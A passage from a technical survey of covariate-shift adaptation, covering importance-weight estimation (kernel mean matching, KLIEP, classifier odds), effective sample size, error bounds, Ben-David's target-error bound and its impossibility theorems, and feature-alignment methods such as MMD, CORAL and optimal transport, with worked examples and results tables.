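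Zadrozny argues that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. An error rate is an average over inputs, so it always depends on P(x), even when the learner is local. For example, the model for young and old patients could be the best possible model for both groups, so that weighted training could not improve it, and its error on a biased sample would still be less than half its target error. Her argument holds for every learner, which makes it more robust than the distinction between local and global learners.

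### When a learner is really local

Zadrozny soon helped to revise those labels in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, which she wrote with Fan, Davidson and colleagues. In it, they argue that the 2004 analysis confused the true P(y|x) with the learner's estimate of it. Selection on x does not change the true probability, but it can change the estimate. If the learner cannot represent the true function, it has to approximate it, and the best approximation depends on where the data are. Logistic regression is therefore local only when the true relation has the logistic form, as it did in the simulation with 1,000 points. The same condition appears in Shimodaira's theory, where weights matter only when the model is misspecified.

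Logistic regression can do badly otherwise, as in this invented case. The source and target shares are the same as in the parabola example, but the label is 1 for 90% of people at x = 1 and for 10% at x = 0 and x = 2.

| x | Source share | Target share | True chance of label 1 | Logistic fit, unweighted | Logistic fit, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 10% | 26% | 83% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 90% | 57% | 57% |
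| 2 | 10% | 45% | 10% | 83% | 26% |

A logistic curve in x can only rise or fall, so it must get one end wrong. When fitted without weights, it gets x = 2 wrong, where the source has few people and the target has many, and it misclassifies 46% of the target. Weighting moves the errors to x = 0 and reduces the target error to 18%. As with the parabola, adding an x² term removes the need for weights.

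Learners that Zadrozny had classed as global can also be immune to selection bias. Fan and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each with 20 true-or-false features, where one feature determined the label's probability and another, irrelevant one influenced selection. Naive Bayes did as well with biased training samples as with unbiased ones. In a similar simulation, decision trees were also unaffected. A soft-margin support vector machine becomes local if a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, because then there are no penalties to add up. The hard-margin version's immunity is of limited use, because it has no solution without such a boundary.

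Their test on real data is less convincing. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of internet newsgroups apart by ten informative words, using the earlier 60% of posts for training and the later 40% for testing. The word "Waco", for example, was common in early posts about guns and later disappeared. For comparison, they shuffled the posts so that training and test data came from the same period. The table gives the smallest and largest change in error from training on earlier posts, across the six pairs.

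| Learner | Change in error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| Naive Bayes | −1.0 to +2.4 |
| Support vector machine | −1.2 to +3.0 |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | −0.8 to +9.8 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that bias can harm logistic regression, but in their results its error barely changed, and it fell on four of the six pairs. A logistic model of ten word counts is surely not exactly right for newsgroup posts, so a misspecified model may lose almost no accuracy if the shift falls where it already fits well. The decision tree, which did so well on the Adult data, did worst here, with its error on posts about guns and the Middle East rising from 10.5% to 20.3%.

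The newsgroups may also not show selection on x alone. Fan and colleagues infer that they do because each group's share of posts stayed the same over time. But P(y|x) can change while those shares stay the same, for example if a word moves from one group's discussions to the other's. Some of the losses may therefore come from conditional shift, which weighting by x cannot correct.

Hein tested the effect of model flexibility under pure covariate shift. The data form a two-by-two checkerboard, with the same class in diagonally opposite squares and no noise. The two lower squares hold 80% of the source points, while one upper square holds 70% of the target points. A linear support vector machine trained on 200 source points had an error of 28.8% on the source and 72.4% on the target, far worse than guessing, because a line that separates the lower squares mislabels both upper ones. With a Gaussian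 kernel, which allows curved boundaries, the error rose only from 5.3% to 7.9%. Based on these results, Hein recommends reweighting for simple classifiers and expects it to make little difference for highly flexible ones with plenty of data.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that Shimodaira's two large-sample results, for correct and misspecified models, also hold for kernel ridge regression, which covers both straight-line models and very flexible ones. Flexible models can also be misspecified, for example when the class contains only smooth functions and the true relation jumps. Weights are still needed in such cases, but the need may be small because a flexible class usually contains a function close to the true one.

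## Estimating the weights, and their cost in variance, 2005 to 2026

Most of the weights so far came from known densities or known selection rates. With real data, an analyst usually has to estimate them from a set of inputs from each domain. Errors in the estimates add to the noise that even exact weights cause.

### Why not divide two estimated densities?

The obvious approach is to estimate p_S and p_T separately, for instance with smoothed histograms, and divide p_T by p_S. In 2006, Huang, Smola and colleagues objected in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in p_S can produce very large weights. Suppose the true densities at some input are 0.05 in the target and 0.01 in the source, so the weight is 5. If the estimate of p_S is 0.002, the weight becomes 25. The same error of 0.008 at an input where p_S is 0.5 would change the weight by less than 2%. Errors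 in p_S therefore distort the weights most where source data are scarce, which is also where the weights tend to be largest.

Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them also wastes effort, because two complicated densities can have a simple ratio. If two hospitals differ only in their mix of young and old patients, age group alone determines the weight, however complicated the distribution of the other measurements. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested this in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, with 100 source inputs from a standard Gaussian and 1,000 target inputs from the same Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation along one axis. The true ratio depends only on that coordinate, but the error of the divided density estimates rose sharply as the number of dimensions increased from 1 to 20. Three methods that estimate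 the ratio directly had smaller errors, as long as their settings suited the data.

### Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues choose weights that give the weighted source the same averages as the target. Matching average age alone could leave the spread of ages wrong. Matching the average of age squared as well would correct the spread, and matching further features would correct finer details. A kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are, does this for a long list of features Φ(x) at once, because k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, and two distributions that agree on the averages of all of them are identical. With such a kernel and support overlap, the weight function β that minimises

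‖ E_T[ Φ(x) ] − E_S[ β(x) Φ(x) ] ‖, subject to β(x) ≥ 0 and E_S[ β(x) ] = 1

is exactly p_T(x)/p_S(x).

In practice, sample averages over n source inputs x_i and m target inputs x′_j replace the expectations. Expanding the squared distance gives a quadratic programme, a standard problem for which fast solvers exist:

minimise ½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, subject to 0 ≤ β_i ≤ B and |Σ_i β_i − n| ≤ nε

Here K_ij = k(x_i, x_j) and κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j). If many target inputs lie near x_i, κ_i is large, which raises β_i. The term with K grows when similar source inputs all have large weights, so the weight is spread across them. B caps each weight, and ε limits how much the average weight can differ from 1.

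For young and old patients, two features are enough, one marking each group. The young make up 90% of the source and 50% of the target, so matching requires 0.9β = 0.5 for the young and 0.1β = 0.5 for the old, which gives the familiar weights of 0.556 and 5.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, even with the correct β, the two sample averages differ by an amount of order √(B²/n + 1/m), where B is the largest value of the ratio. The number of dimensions does not appear in this expression, but if B is ten times larger, keeping B²/n the same requires a hundred times as many source inputs.

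They ran 23 experiments on deliberately biased training samples. Kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in all 23 and was the most accurate method in 13, ahead even of weights based on the true selection probabilities. One likely reason is that matching also corrects chance imbalances in the sample. If 1,000 source patients happen to include 80 old ones instead of the expected 100, the true weights give old patients 44% of the total weight, while matched weights give them 50%, their share of the target population.

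In one experiment on breast cancer data, matching helped even though selection depended on the diagnosis, which violates covariate shift. But the nine measurements in that dataset almost determine the diagnosis, so selecting on the diagnosis is close to selecting on the inputs. We shouldn't expect the same benefit when the label is harder to predict.

The method returns weights only for the training inputs and no function for computing them on new ones. Analysts therefore cannot score the weights on held-out inputs, the usual way to choose the kernel width (the distance within which two inputs count as similar).

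### KLIEP

The method of Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), does produce a function. It models the ratio as a sum of bumps centred on target inputs:

ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l exp( −‖x − c_l‖² / 2σ² ), with every α_l ≥ 0

Multiplying ŵ by the source density gives an estimate of the target density. KLIEP makes this estimate as close as possible to the true p_T in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

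KL( p_T ‖ ŵ p_S ) = E_T[ log( p_T(x)/p_S(x) ) ] − E_T[ log ŵ(x) ]

The first term does not depend on ŵ, so only the second matters, and the target inputs are enough to estimate it. Without a constraint, the analyst could make log ŵ as large as desired. But ŵ p_S has to be a probability density, so ŵ must average 1 over the source. The problem becomes

maximise Σ_j log ŵ(x′_j), subject to (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) = 1

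Every local optimum of this problem is also a global one, so gradient ascent with a correction after each step finds the solution. In the age example, the problem is to maximise 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. The solution is a = 0.556 for the young and b = 5 for the old.

The analyst chooses the width σ by setting aside part of the target inputs, fitting ŵ with the rest for each candidate width, and keeping the width with the highest average log ŵ on the part set aside. This needs no labelled data, and unlabelled target inputs are usually plentiful.

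### A classifier for source and target

The third direct method turns the problem into ordinary classification. Pool the n source inputs with the m target inputs, and train a classifier to estimate q(x), the probability that an input in the pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) = m p_T(x) / ( m p_T(x) + n p_S(x) )

Dividing q by 1 − q removes the denominator and leaves the odds:

q(x) / ( 1 − q(x) ) = (m/n) · p_T(x) / p_S(x)

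w(x) = (n/m) · q(x) / ( 1 − q(x) )

A pool of 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients contains 100 old patients from the source and 500 from the target. An old patient therefore comes from the target with probability 0.833, which gives odds of 5. For the young, the counts are 900 and 500, and the odds are 0.556.

Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used to estimate the weights, but the probabilities have to be accurate, not just on the right side of one half. With equal sample sizes, a q of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a q of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, though both classify the input the same way. Logistic regression makes the log of the ratio a linear function of the features, which is exactly right for two Gaussians with the same covariance and different means.

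Sugiyama and colleagues compared all these methods on nine standard datasets with 7 to 21 inputs. They used 100 labelled source examples and 500 target examples, chosen to favour large values of one randomly chosen input. The table shows the test error relative to training without weights.

| Source of the weights | Average error | Range over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
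| Two density estimates, divided | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |

KLIEP was the only method that never did worse than no weighting, although its average gain was just 6%. Kernel mean matching could nearly double the error with a badly chosen width, which fits poorly with its consistent success in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. KLIEP's inventors ran this comparison, and their table shows kernel mean matching only at fixed widths because the method has no procedure for choosing one.

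### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Even with good weights, analysts must still choose how complex the model should be and what power λ to apply to the weights. They normally do this by cross-validation, in which they split the labelled data into parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out and repeat for each part. Since all the parts come from the source, the result estimates source error. This makes it a poor guide to λ in particular, because the unweighted fit minimises source error.

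Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the importance weight. If f₋ⱼ is the model trained on everything except example j, the leave-one-out version is

(1/n) Σ_j w(x_j) ℓ( f₋ⱼ(x_j), y_j )

f₋ⱼ is trained without example j, so it counts as a fixed predictor and the importance-weighting identity applies. Each term's expected value is the target error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss and any learning algorithm, so the method also works for classification, unlike earlier ways of choosing models under covariate shift.

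They tested it by fitting a straight line to a curve. The 150 source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they chose λ from 0, 0.1, …, 1. Ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356, and the weighted version gave 0.077. Always picking the λ with the lowest test error, which requires the target labels, would have given 0.069. These results used the known densities, but estimating the densities changed them only slightly, as one would expect with a single input.

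Importance-weighted cross-validation requires the weights to be fixed in advance, so it cannot be used to choose between ways of estimating the density ratio. KLIEP's separate check on target inputs is useful for this reason.

### Effective sample size

To measure how much noise the weights add, suppose that n observations have independent noise of variance σ². Their weighted average has variance σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)², while a plain average of N observations has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

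N = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Importance weights average 1 over the source, because E_S[w] = ∫ p_T(x) dx = 1. In a large sample, the effective sample size is therefore n divided by the mean squared weight, which equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. Any variation in the weights therefore reduces precision.

For the young and old patients, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the 1,000 source patients count as about 360. This is better than Zadrozny's rejection sampling, which would keep about 200.

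The formula assumes equal noise everywhere and is exact only for an average, but it works fairly well for fitted models. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, the mean squared weight is 2.5, so the 20 labels should count as 8. By exact calculation, the weighted line is as precise as an unweighted line fitted to 8.5 labels from the target. In the cross-validation experiment, the mean squared weight is about 15, so the 150 source labels count as only 10.

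An effective sample size calculated from the sample can be high even when the sample misses part of the target. If a sample happened to contain no old patients, all its weights would be equal and the formula would return the full n, although the estimate would ignore half of the target. The average weight would indicate the problem, because it would be 0.556, well below 1.

### Bounds for bounded and unbounded weights

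The same quantity, the mean squared weight, determines how far a weighted error estimate can be from the truth. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), start with weights that never exceed some number M. For a fixed predictor and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ weighted source error + 2M log(1/δ) / 3n + √( 2 E_S[w²] log(1/δ) / n )

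This follows from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average can be from its expectation, because the variance of w·ℓ is at most E_S[w²]. The square-root term is usually the larger of the two, and it depends on n only through n / E_S[w²], the effective sample size. With 1,000 source patients, M = 5 and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to 0.139, so a weighted error of 17.5% guarantees a target error below 31.4%. With 1,000 labelled patients from the target, the margin would be 0.079.

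Many ratios have no upper limit, which makes M infinite and this bound useless. Cortes and colleagues show that a guarantee is still possible if the mean squared weight is finite, a condition they relate to the Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For a class of predictors of limited complexity, the gap between weighted source error and target error then shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes about 6.3 times as much data rather than 4 times.

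Whether the condition holds can depend on small differences. If the source and target are Gaussians with the same mean and the target is more spread out, the ratio is always unbounded, but the mean squared weight is finite as long as the target's variance is less than twice the source's, and infinite otherwise. When it is infinite, a weighted estimate would still converge eventually, but a few rare, very large weights would dominate any sample of realistic size.

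### High-dimensional inputs

Small shifts in many features add up to a large shift overall. If the features are independent, the weight of an input is the product of the weights for its separate features, and the mean squared weights also multiply. For a Gaussian feature whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(δ²), so if d such features each move by half a standard deviation, the overall mean squared weight is exp(d/4).

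| Shifted features | Mean squared weight | 1,000 examples count as | Error of the best source-or-target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779 | 40% |
| 5 | 3.49 | 287 | 29% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82 | 21% |
| 20 | 148 | 7 | 13% |

No single feature differs much between the two domains, and support overlap holds throughout. But with 20 features, the typical source input is unlike the typical target input, and the few source inputs that resemble the target get nearly all the weight. The classifier column also shows that the better a classifier can separate the domains, the less useful the source data are for weighting.

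This cost is separate from the difficulty of estimating a ratio in many dimensions. In the KLIEP simulation with Gaussian inputs, only one coordinate shifted, so the mean squared weight was 2.72 whether there was one dimension or 20. Dividing one estimated density by another gave a larger error as dimensions were added, and that increase came entirely from estimation. Real datasets with many inputs often have both problems.

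### Estimating ratios without an upper limit

Most theory for estimated weights assumes that the density ratio is either bounded or known exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its example has a source distribution that is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and a target with density −log x, so the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. Kernel methods have trouble estimating such a ratio directly because the functions they can fit are all bounded.

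Their solution is to compare the target with a mixture of the two domains, containing a share α of target and 1 − α of source. The resulting relative ratio is

φ(x) = w(x) / ( α w(x) + 1 − α )

It can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, a weight of 5 becomes 1.67 and a weight of 99 becomes 1.98. They estimate φ with a version of kernel mean matching and then convert it back:

w(x) = (1 − α) φ(x) / ( 1 − α φ(x) )

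Converting φ to a weight magnifies errors when φ is near its limit. Estimating φ as 1.99 instead of 1.98 changes the weight from 99 to 199. So before converting, they cap φ at the value that gives a maximum weight D, and let D grow slowly with the sample size.

The theorems require the relative ratio to be smooth and the weights to have a finite moment of some order above 2, slightly more than Cortes and colleagues need. If all moments are finite, as in the −log x example, and there are enough unlabelled inputs, regression with the estimated weights converges almost as fast as the best possible method. For the least smooth ratios the theorems allow, the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain must grow as the square of the number of labels, so 1,000 labels would require a million from each domain, ignoring constants. For smoother ratios the exponent is closer to 1.

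The results are purely theoretical and assume that the kernel model contains the true relation, in which case unweighted training also converges to the right function. The theorems therefore show how much data it takes to estimate unbounded weights safely, but not that the weights are needed. Liu and colleagues leave the misspecified case as an open problem.

### Weights in a learned space

If only a few features affect the label, the others add variation to the weights without improving the prediction. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to remove that variation. They first train a network on labelled source data to compress each input into a short representation that keeps what is relevant to the label. They then train a classifier to tell source representations from target ones and convert its odds into weights. Finally, they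 fit a weighted predictor on the representations.

The new weight of a representation is the average of the original weights over all source inputs that share it. Averaging removes variation, so the mean squared weight cannot increase. The estimate of target error remains correct if the representation is sufficient, meaning the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

In the paper's simple model, each input coordinate j is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source, and its target density is tilted by an amount τ_j between −1 and 1. Only one coordinate affects the label. Including any other coordinate in the weights multiplies the main term of the excess error by 1 + τ_j²/3. This factor is also the coordinate's mean squared weight, so the increase is exactly what the effective sample size predicts. Including twenty irrelevant coordinates, each with a tilt of 0.9, would make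 this term about 119 times as large.

Jiao and colleagues also bound the error of neural networks trained this way. Their convergence rate depends on the dimension of the representation, d, instead of the dimension of the input, p. If all the functions involved are equally smooth, with smoothness β, the bound shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)). For β = 2 and d = 5, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data. For p = 100 it takes 2⁵² times as much, which is impractical. However, the result relies on strong assumptions: the ratio must be bounded above and away from zero, and the learned representation must be exactly sufficient. A network trained on source labels could easily miss a feature that matters only for inputs that are rare in the source, which are the inputs weighting is supposed to emphasise.

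The experiments compare four variants on two simulated datasets, three small medical datasets and Office-Caltech, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources. The figures are target accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Learned features, weights from them | Learned features, weights from raw inputs | Learned features, no weights | Raw inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
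| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weights estimated from the learned features helped on all six datasets, but on the photographs they added only about 2 points, while learning the features added about 30. Weights estimated from the raw inputs made the results worse on Moon. The experiments also differ from the theory, because Jiao and colleagues raised the estimated weights to a power below 1 to make them less extreme, as Shimodaira had proposed. When they started from networks pretrained on a large image collection, their method did worse than a source-only model on some targets. On photographs from Amazon, for example, it scored 85.9% against the source-only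 model's 95.8%.

### Nearest neighbours instead of a ratio

Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, estimate an average over the target, such as mean rainfall or a fixed model's error, rather than train a predictor. Instead of modelling the ratio, they weight the source inputs to minimise their Wasserstein distance to the target inputs. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is still usable when two samples have no points in common.

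The solution has no parameters to tune. It assigns the probability of each of the m target inputs, 1/m, to the nearest source input, so a source input that is nearest to three of 100 target inputs gets 3% of the total. This gives the same estimate as filling in each missing target label with the label of its nearest source neighbour and averaging, a method that survey statisticians already used.

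Lang and colleagues conclude that this estimator can beat the theoretical limit on precision for a broad class of standard estimators. That claim is doubtful, because their variance formula treats each target input as if it had its own label, when several often borrow the same one. With one input variable, no shift and equally many source and target inputs, the square of the number of times a label is borrowed averages 2.5, so label noise contributes 2.5 times as much variance as it would if each label were used once. The true weights here are all 1, yet 1,000 labels reduce the effect of label noise only as much as 400 labels used once each. The simulations would hardly reveal this, because the labels had little noise.

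The theory also requires the squared distance from a target input to its nearest source neighbour to shrink faster than 1/n. In d dimensions, it typically shrinks as n^(−2/d), so for continuous inputs the condition holds only when d = 1.

The estimator did well on weather records from Bangladesh. Lang and colleagues repeatedly drew 6,000 records, hid some of the rainfall values with a probability that depended on the year, and estimated the overall mean. Over 100 repetitions, the average squared error was 2.66 in the paper's units, against 3.07 to 3.17 for four standard methods that model the rainfall, the chance of a missing value or both. Ignoring the missing records gave 3.98. The errors varied a lot between repetitions (standard deviation about 3.8), and the four standard methods all used linear models, so the advantage may not hold against better-tuned methods.

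## The target-error bound and methods that align features, 2006 to 2018

When the domains differ in many features, almost no source inputs may resemble target inputs, so importance weighting works poorly. The main alternative is distribution alignment. Much of the argument for this approach is based on an inequality that limits how far a classifier's target error can exceed its source error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a first version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006).

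### Deriving the bound

Most later work uses the version of the bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It concerns a class H of classifiers that output 0 or 1, such as all those with straight-line boundaries. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the source and target errors of a classifier h, and ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) are the shares of source and target inputs on which classifiers h and h′ disagree.

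The joint optimal error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If h* is the classifier that reaches it, then

J = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

The discrepancy compares the inputs of the two domains without using labels. Take any two classifiers in H and find how often they disagree in the source and how often in the target. The discrepancy is the largest gap that any pair produces:

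D = max | ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) |, over all h and h′ in H

Ben-David and colleagues work with twice this number and call it the HΔH-divergence. The total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs, is more familiar, but nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution. It also counts differences that could never affect a classifier in H, while the discrepancy counts only regions where two classifiers in H could disagree.

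The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree there:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

By the definition of D, the two classifiers disagree at most D more often in the target than in the source:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + D

If they disagree about a source input, at least one of them is wrong about it:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

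Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + J

It holds for every classifier in H, and it doesn't assume covariate shift or support overlap. This generality can make the bound very loose. The earlier model errs on 5% of young patients and 30% of old ones, and old patients are 10% of the source and 50% of the target. If age group is the only input, two classifiers that disagree on all old patients and no young ones give D = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. No classifier can do better than this model on either group, so J is 7.5% + 17.5% = 25%. The bound is then 7.5% + 40% + 25% = 72.5%, but the true target error is 17.5%. Importance weighting recovers the true figure, but only because covariate shift and support overlap both hold in this example.

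### Estimating the discrepancy with a domain classifier

A classifier that tries to tell the domains apart can estimate the discrepancy. Pool equal numbers of source and target inputs, and let g output 1 when it guesses that an input came from the target. Its error rate is

err(g) = ½ ( P_S[g = 1] + P_T[g = 0] ) = ½ ( 1 − ( P_T[g = 1] − P_S[g = 1] ) )

The gap between the two probabilities is therefore 1 − 2 err(g), and the most accurate domain classifier finds the largest gap. If g can be any region where two classifiers in H disagree, and H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, this largest gap is D:

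D = 1 − 2 err_min

In the patient example, the best domain classifier guesses "target" for every old patient. It is wrong about 10% of the source and 50% of the target, an average of 30%, which gives D = 0.4 as before. An error of 50% means the classifier cannot separate the domains at all, and D is zero. In the earlier Gaussian example with 20 shifted features, the best domain classifier had an error of 13%, so D is 0.74.

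In practice the estimate is rougher. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues train one on a smoother loss. They also search within H itself instead of the richer set of disagreement regions, so their estimate tends to be too low. The full theorem adds a correction for the finite number of unlabelled inputs. For linear classifiers with 1,600 features and 5,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, this correction is about 9.7, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

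The bound is useful mainly for comparing domains. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on the task of classifying Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as positive or negative. With clothing as the target, training on products whose reviews a linear classifier could more easily tell apart from clothing reviews led to higher target error.

They also analysed learning from a mix of source data and some labelled target data. With linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, and a discrepancy and joint optimal error that together come to about 0.7, their bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, even unlimited source data would do more harm than good, which is negative transfer in the sense of Wang and colleagues.

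### From the bound to a training objective

The 2006 paper applied its bound to features. A function R turns each input into features, and a classifier in H takes those features as its input. Both the source error and the discrepancy depend on R, which the analyst can choose. The paper compared three choices of R for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. The distance in the table is an estimate that runs from 0 (indistinguishable domains) to 2 (perfectly separable ones).

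| Features | Training loss on source | Distance between domains | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations from structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each word feature by how often it occurs alongside "pivot" features that are common in both domains. A biomedical term and a financial term that keep similar company then get similar features. The random combinations also hid the difference between the domains, but they destroyed the information about word types as well, and target error more than doubled. (A sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but its own table and argument are clear.)

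Ben-David and colleagues assumed that the joint optimal error is small for any reasonable features, so they suggested learning the representation R to directly make both the source error and the discrepancy small. Most later alignment methods start from this idea. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers often justify domain-adversarial methods as a way to minimise two of the bound's three terms.

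Researchers had reasons to set the joint optimal error J aside. Estimating it takes target labels, and as the 2010 paper observes, someone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. J was also plausibly small in the review experiments, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for any product. But the 2006 theorem holds for a fixed representation R, and every R has its own J. Training that changes R can therefore change J, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved that J can grow while the discrepancy shrinks to zero.

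### The impossibility theorems of 2010

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can do without the assumption of a small joint optimal error if it sees no target labels. They studied three assumptions: the inputs of the two domains are similar, some classifier in the class has low error on both domains, and covariate shift holds. For any such algorithm, covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success.

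A classifier can get every target example wrong even when covariate shift holds and the discrepancy is tiny. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to a million, and the source contains only the even numbers and the target only the odd ones. H contains threshold classifiers, which give one label up to some number and the other label after it. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of consecutive numbers, which contains almost the same share of the even numbers as of the odd ones, so D is almost zero. Let even numbers have label 0 and odd numbers have label 1. The label depends only on the input, so covariate shift holds. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere makes no mistakes on the source and is wrong on the whole target. If odd numbers had label 0 instead, the learner would have seen the same data, and the same classifier would have made no mistakes on the target.

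In that example the joint optimal error is about 1, because every threshold that does well on one kind of number does badly on the other. The opposite failure occurs when the source has no old patients. Some classifier may then be right about every patient, but we cannot identify it from the data.

The same paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting the source to resemble the target greatly improves the result for one task and badly damages it for the other. This is consistent with Shimodaira's result for misspecified models, which assumes support overlap, a known density ratio and a very large sample. Ben-David and Urner later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions the total sample a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of that sample can be unlabelled target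 inputs, which are often cheap to collect.

### Matching means, covariances and whole distributions

Most alignment methods of this period add a penalty to the training loss:

label loss on the source + λ × distance between source features and target features

The methods differ in how they measure the distance. The constant λ sets the strength of the alignment and is unrelated to Shimodaira's power.

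**Kernel means.** The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the average source feature vector and the average target one, which ignores differences in spread. As in kernel mean matching, a kernel k compares many averages at once. For source features z_i and target features z′_j, the squared distance between the kernel means, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(1/n²) Σ k(z_i, z_k) + (1/m²) Σ k(z′_j, z′_l) − (2/nm) Σ k(z_i, z′_j)

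where each sum runs over all pairs. It is small when inputs from different domains are on average as similar as inputs from the same domain. Kernel mean matching minimises the same distance over the weights, and an alignment network minimises it over the features. Tzeng and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014 with plain averages, and Long and Wang did so in 2015 with kernels.

**Covariances.** CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is a 2016 method by Baochen Sun and colleagues. It matches how much features vary and how they vary together. With source and target covariance matrices C_S and C_T, it looks for the linear transformation A that minimises

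‖ Aᵀ C_S A − C_T ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. If C_S is invertible, A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2) makes the distance zero. The first factor removes the source's correlations and the second imposes the target's. The analyst transforms the source features, usually after adding a small constant to the diagonals to keep the inverse stable, and trains a classifier on the result. No repeated optimisation is necessary. A version for deep networks instead adds ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d² to the training loss, where d is the number of features. If a new scanner doubles the spread of every measurement, CORAL doubles the spread of the source measurements to match. It ignores differences in shape that leave the covariances unchanged.

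**Optimal transport.** This approach looks for the cheapest way to move the source inputs onto the target inputs. A plan γ records how much probability goes from each source point to each target point:

minimise Σ γ_ij ‖z_i − z′_j‖², subject to γ_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j γ_ij = 1/n and Σ_i γ_ij = 1/m

The constraints require every source point to send out all its probability and every target point to receive its full share. Each source point then moves to the weighted average of its destinations and keeps its label, and a classifier trains on the moved points. Suppose the old scanner read 0 for a healthy patient and 1 for a sick one, and the new scanner reads 10 and 11. Sending 0 to 10 and 1 to 11 gives a total squared distance of 100 + 100 = 200, while sending 0 to 11 and 1 to 10 gives 121 + 81 = 202. Transport therefore keeps the order, which is correct if the new scanner adds 10. If the new scanner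 also reverses the scale, the unlabelled readings are still 10 and 11, so transport swaps the two diagnoses.

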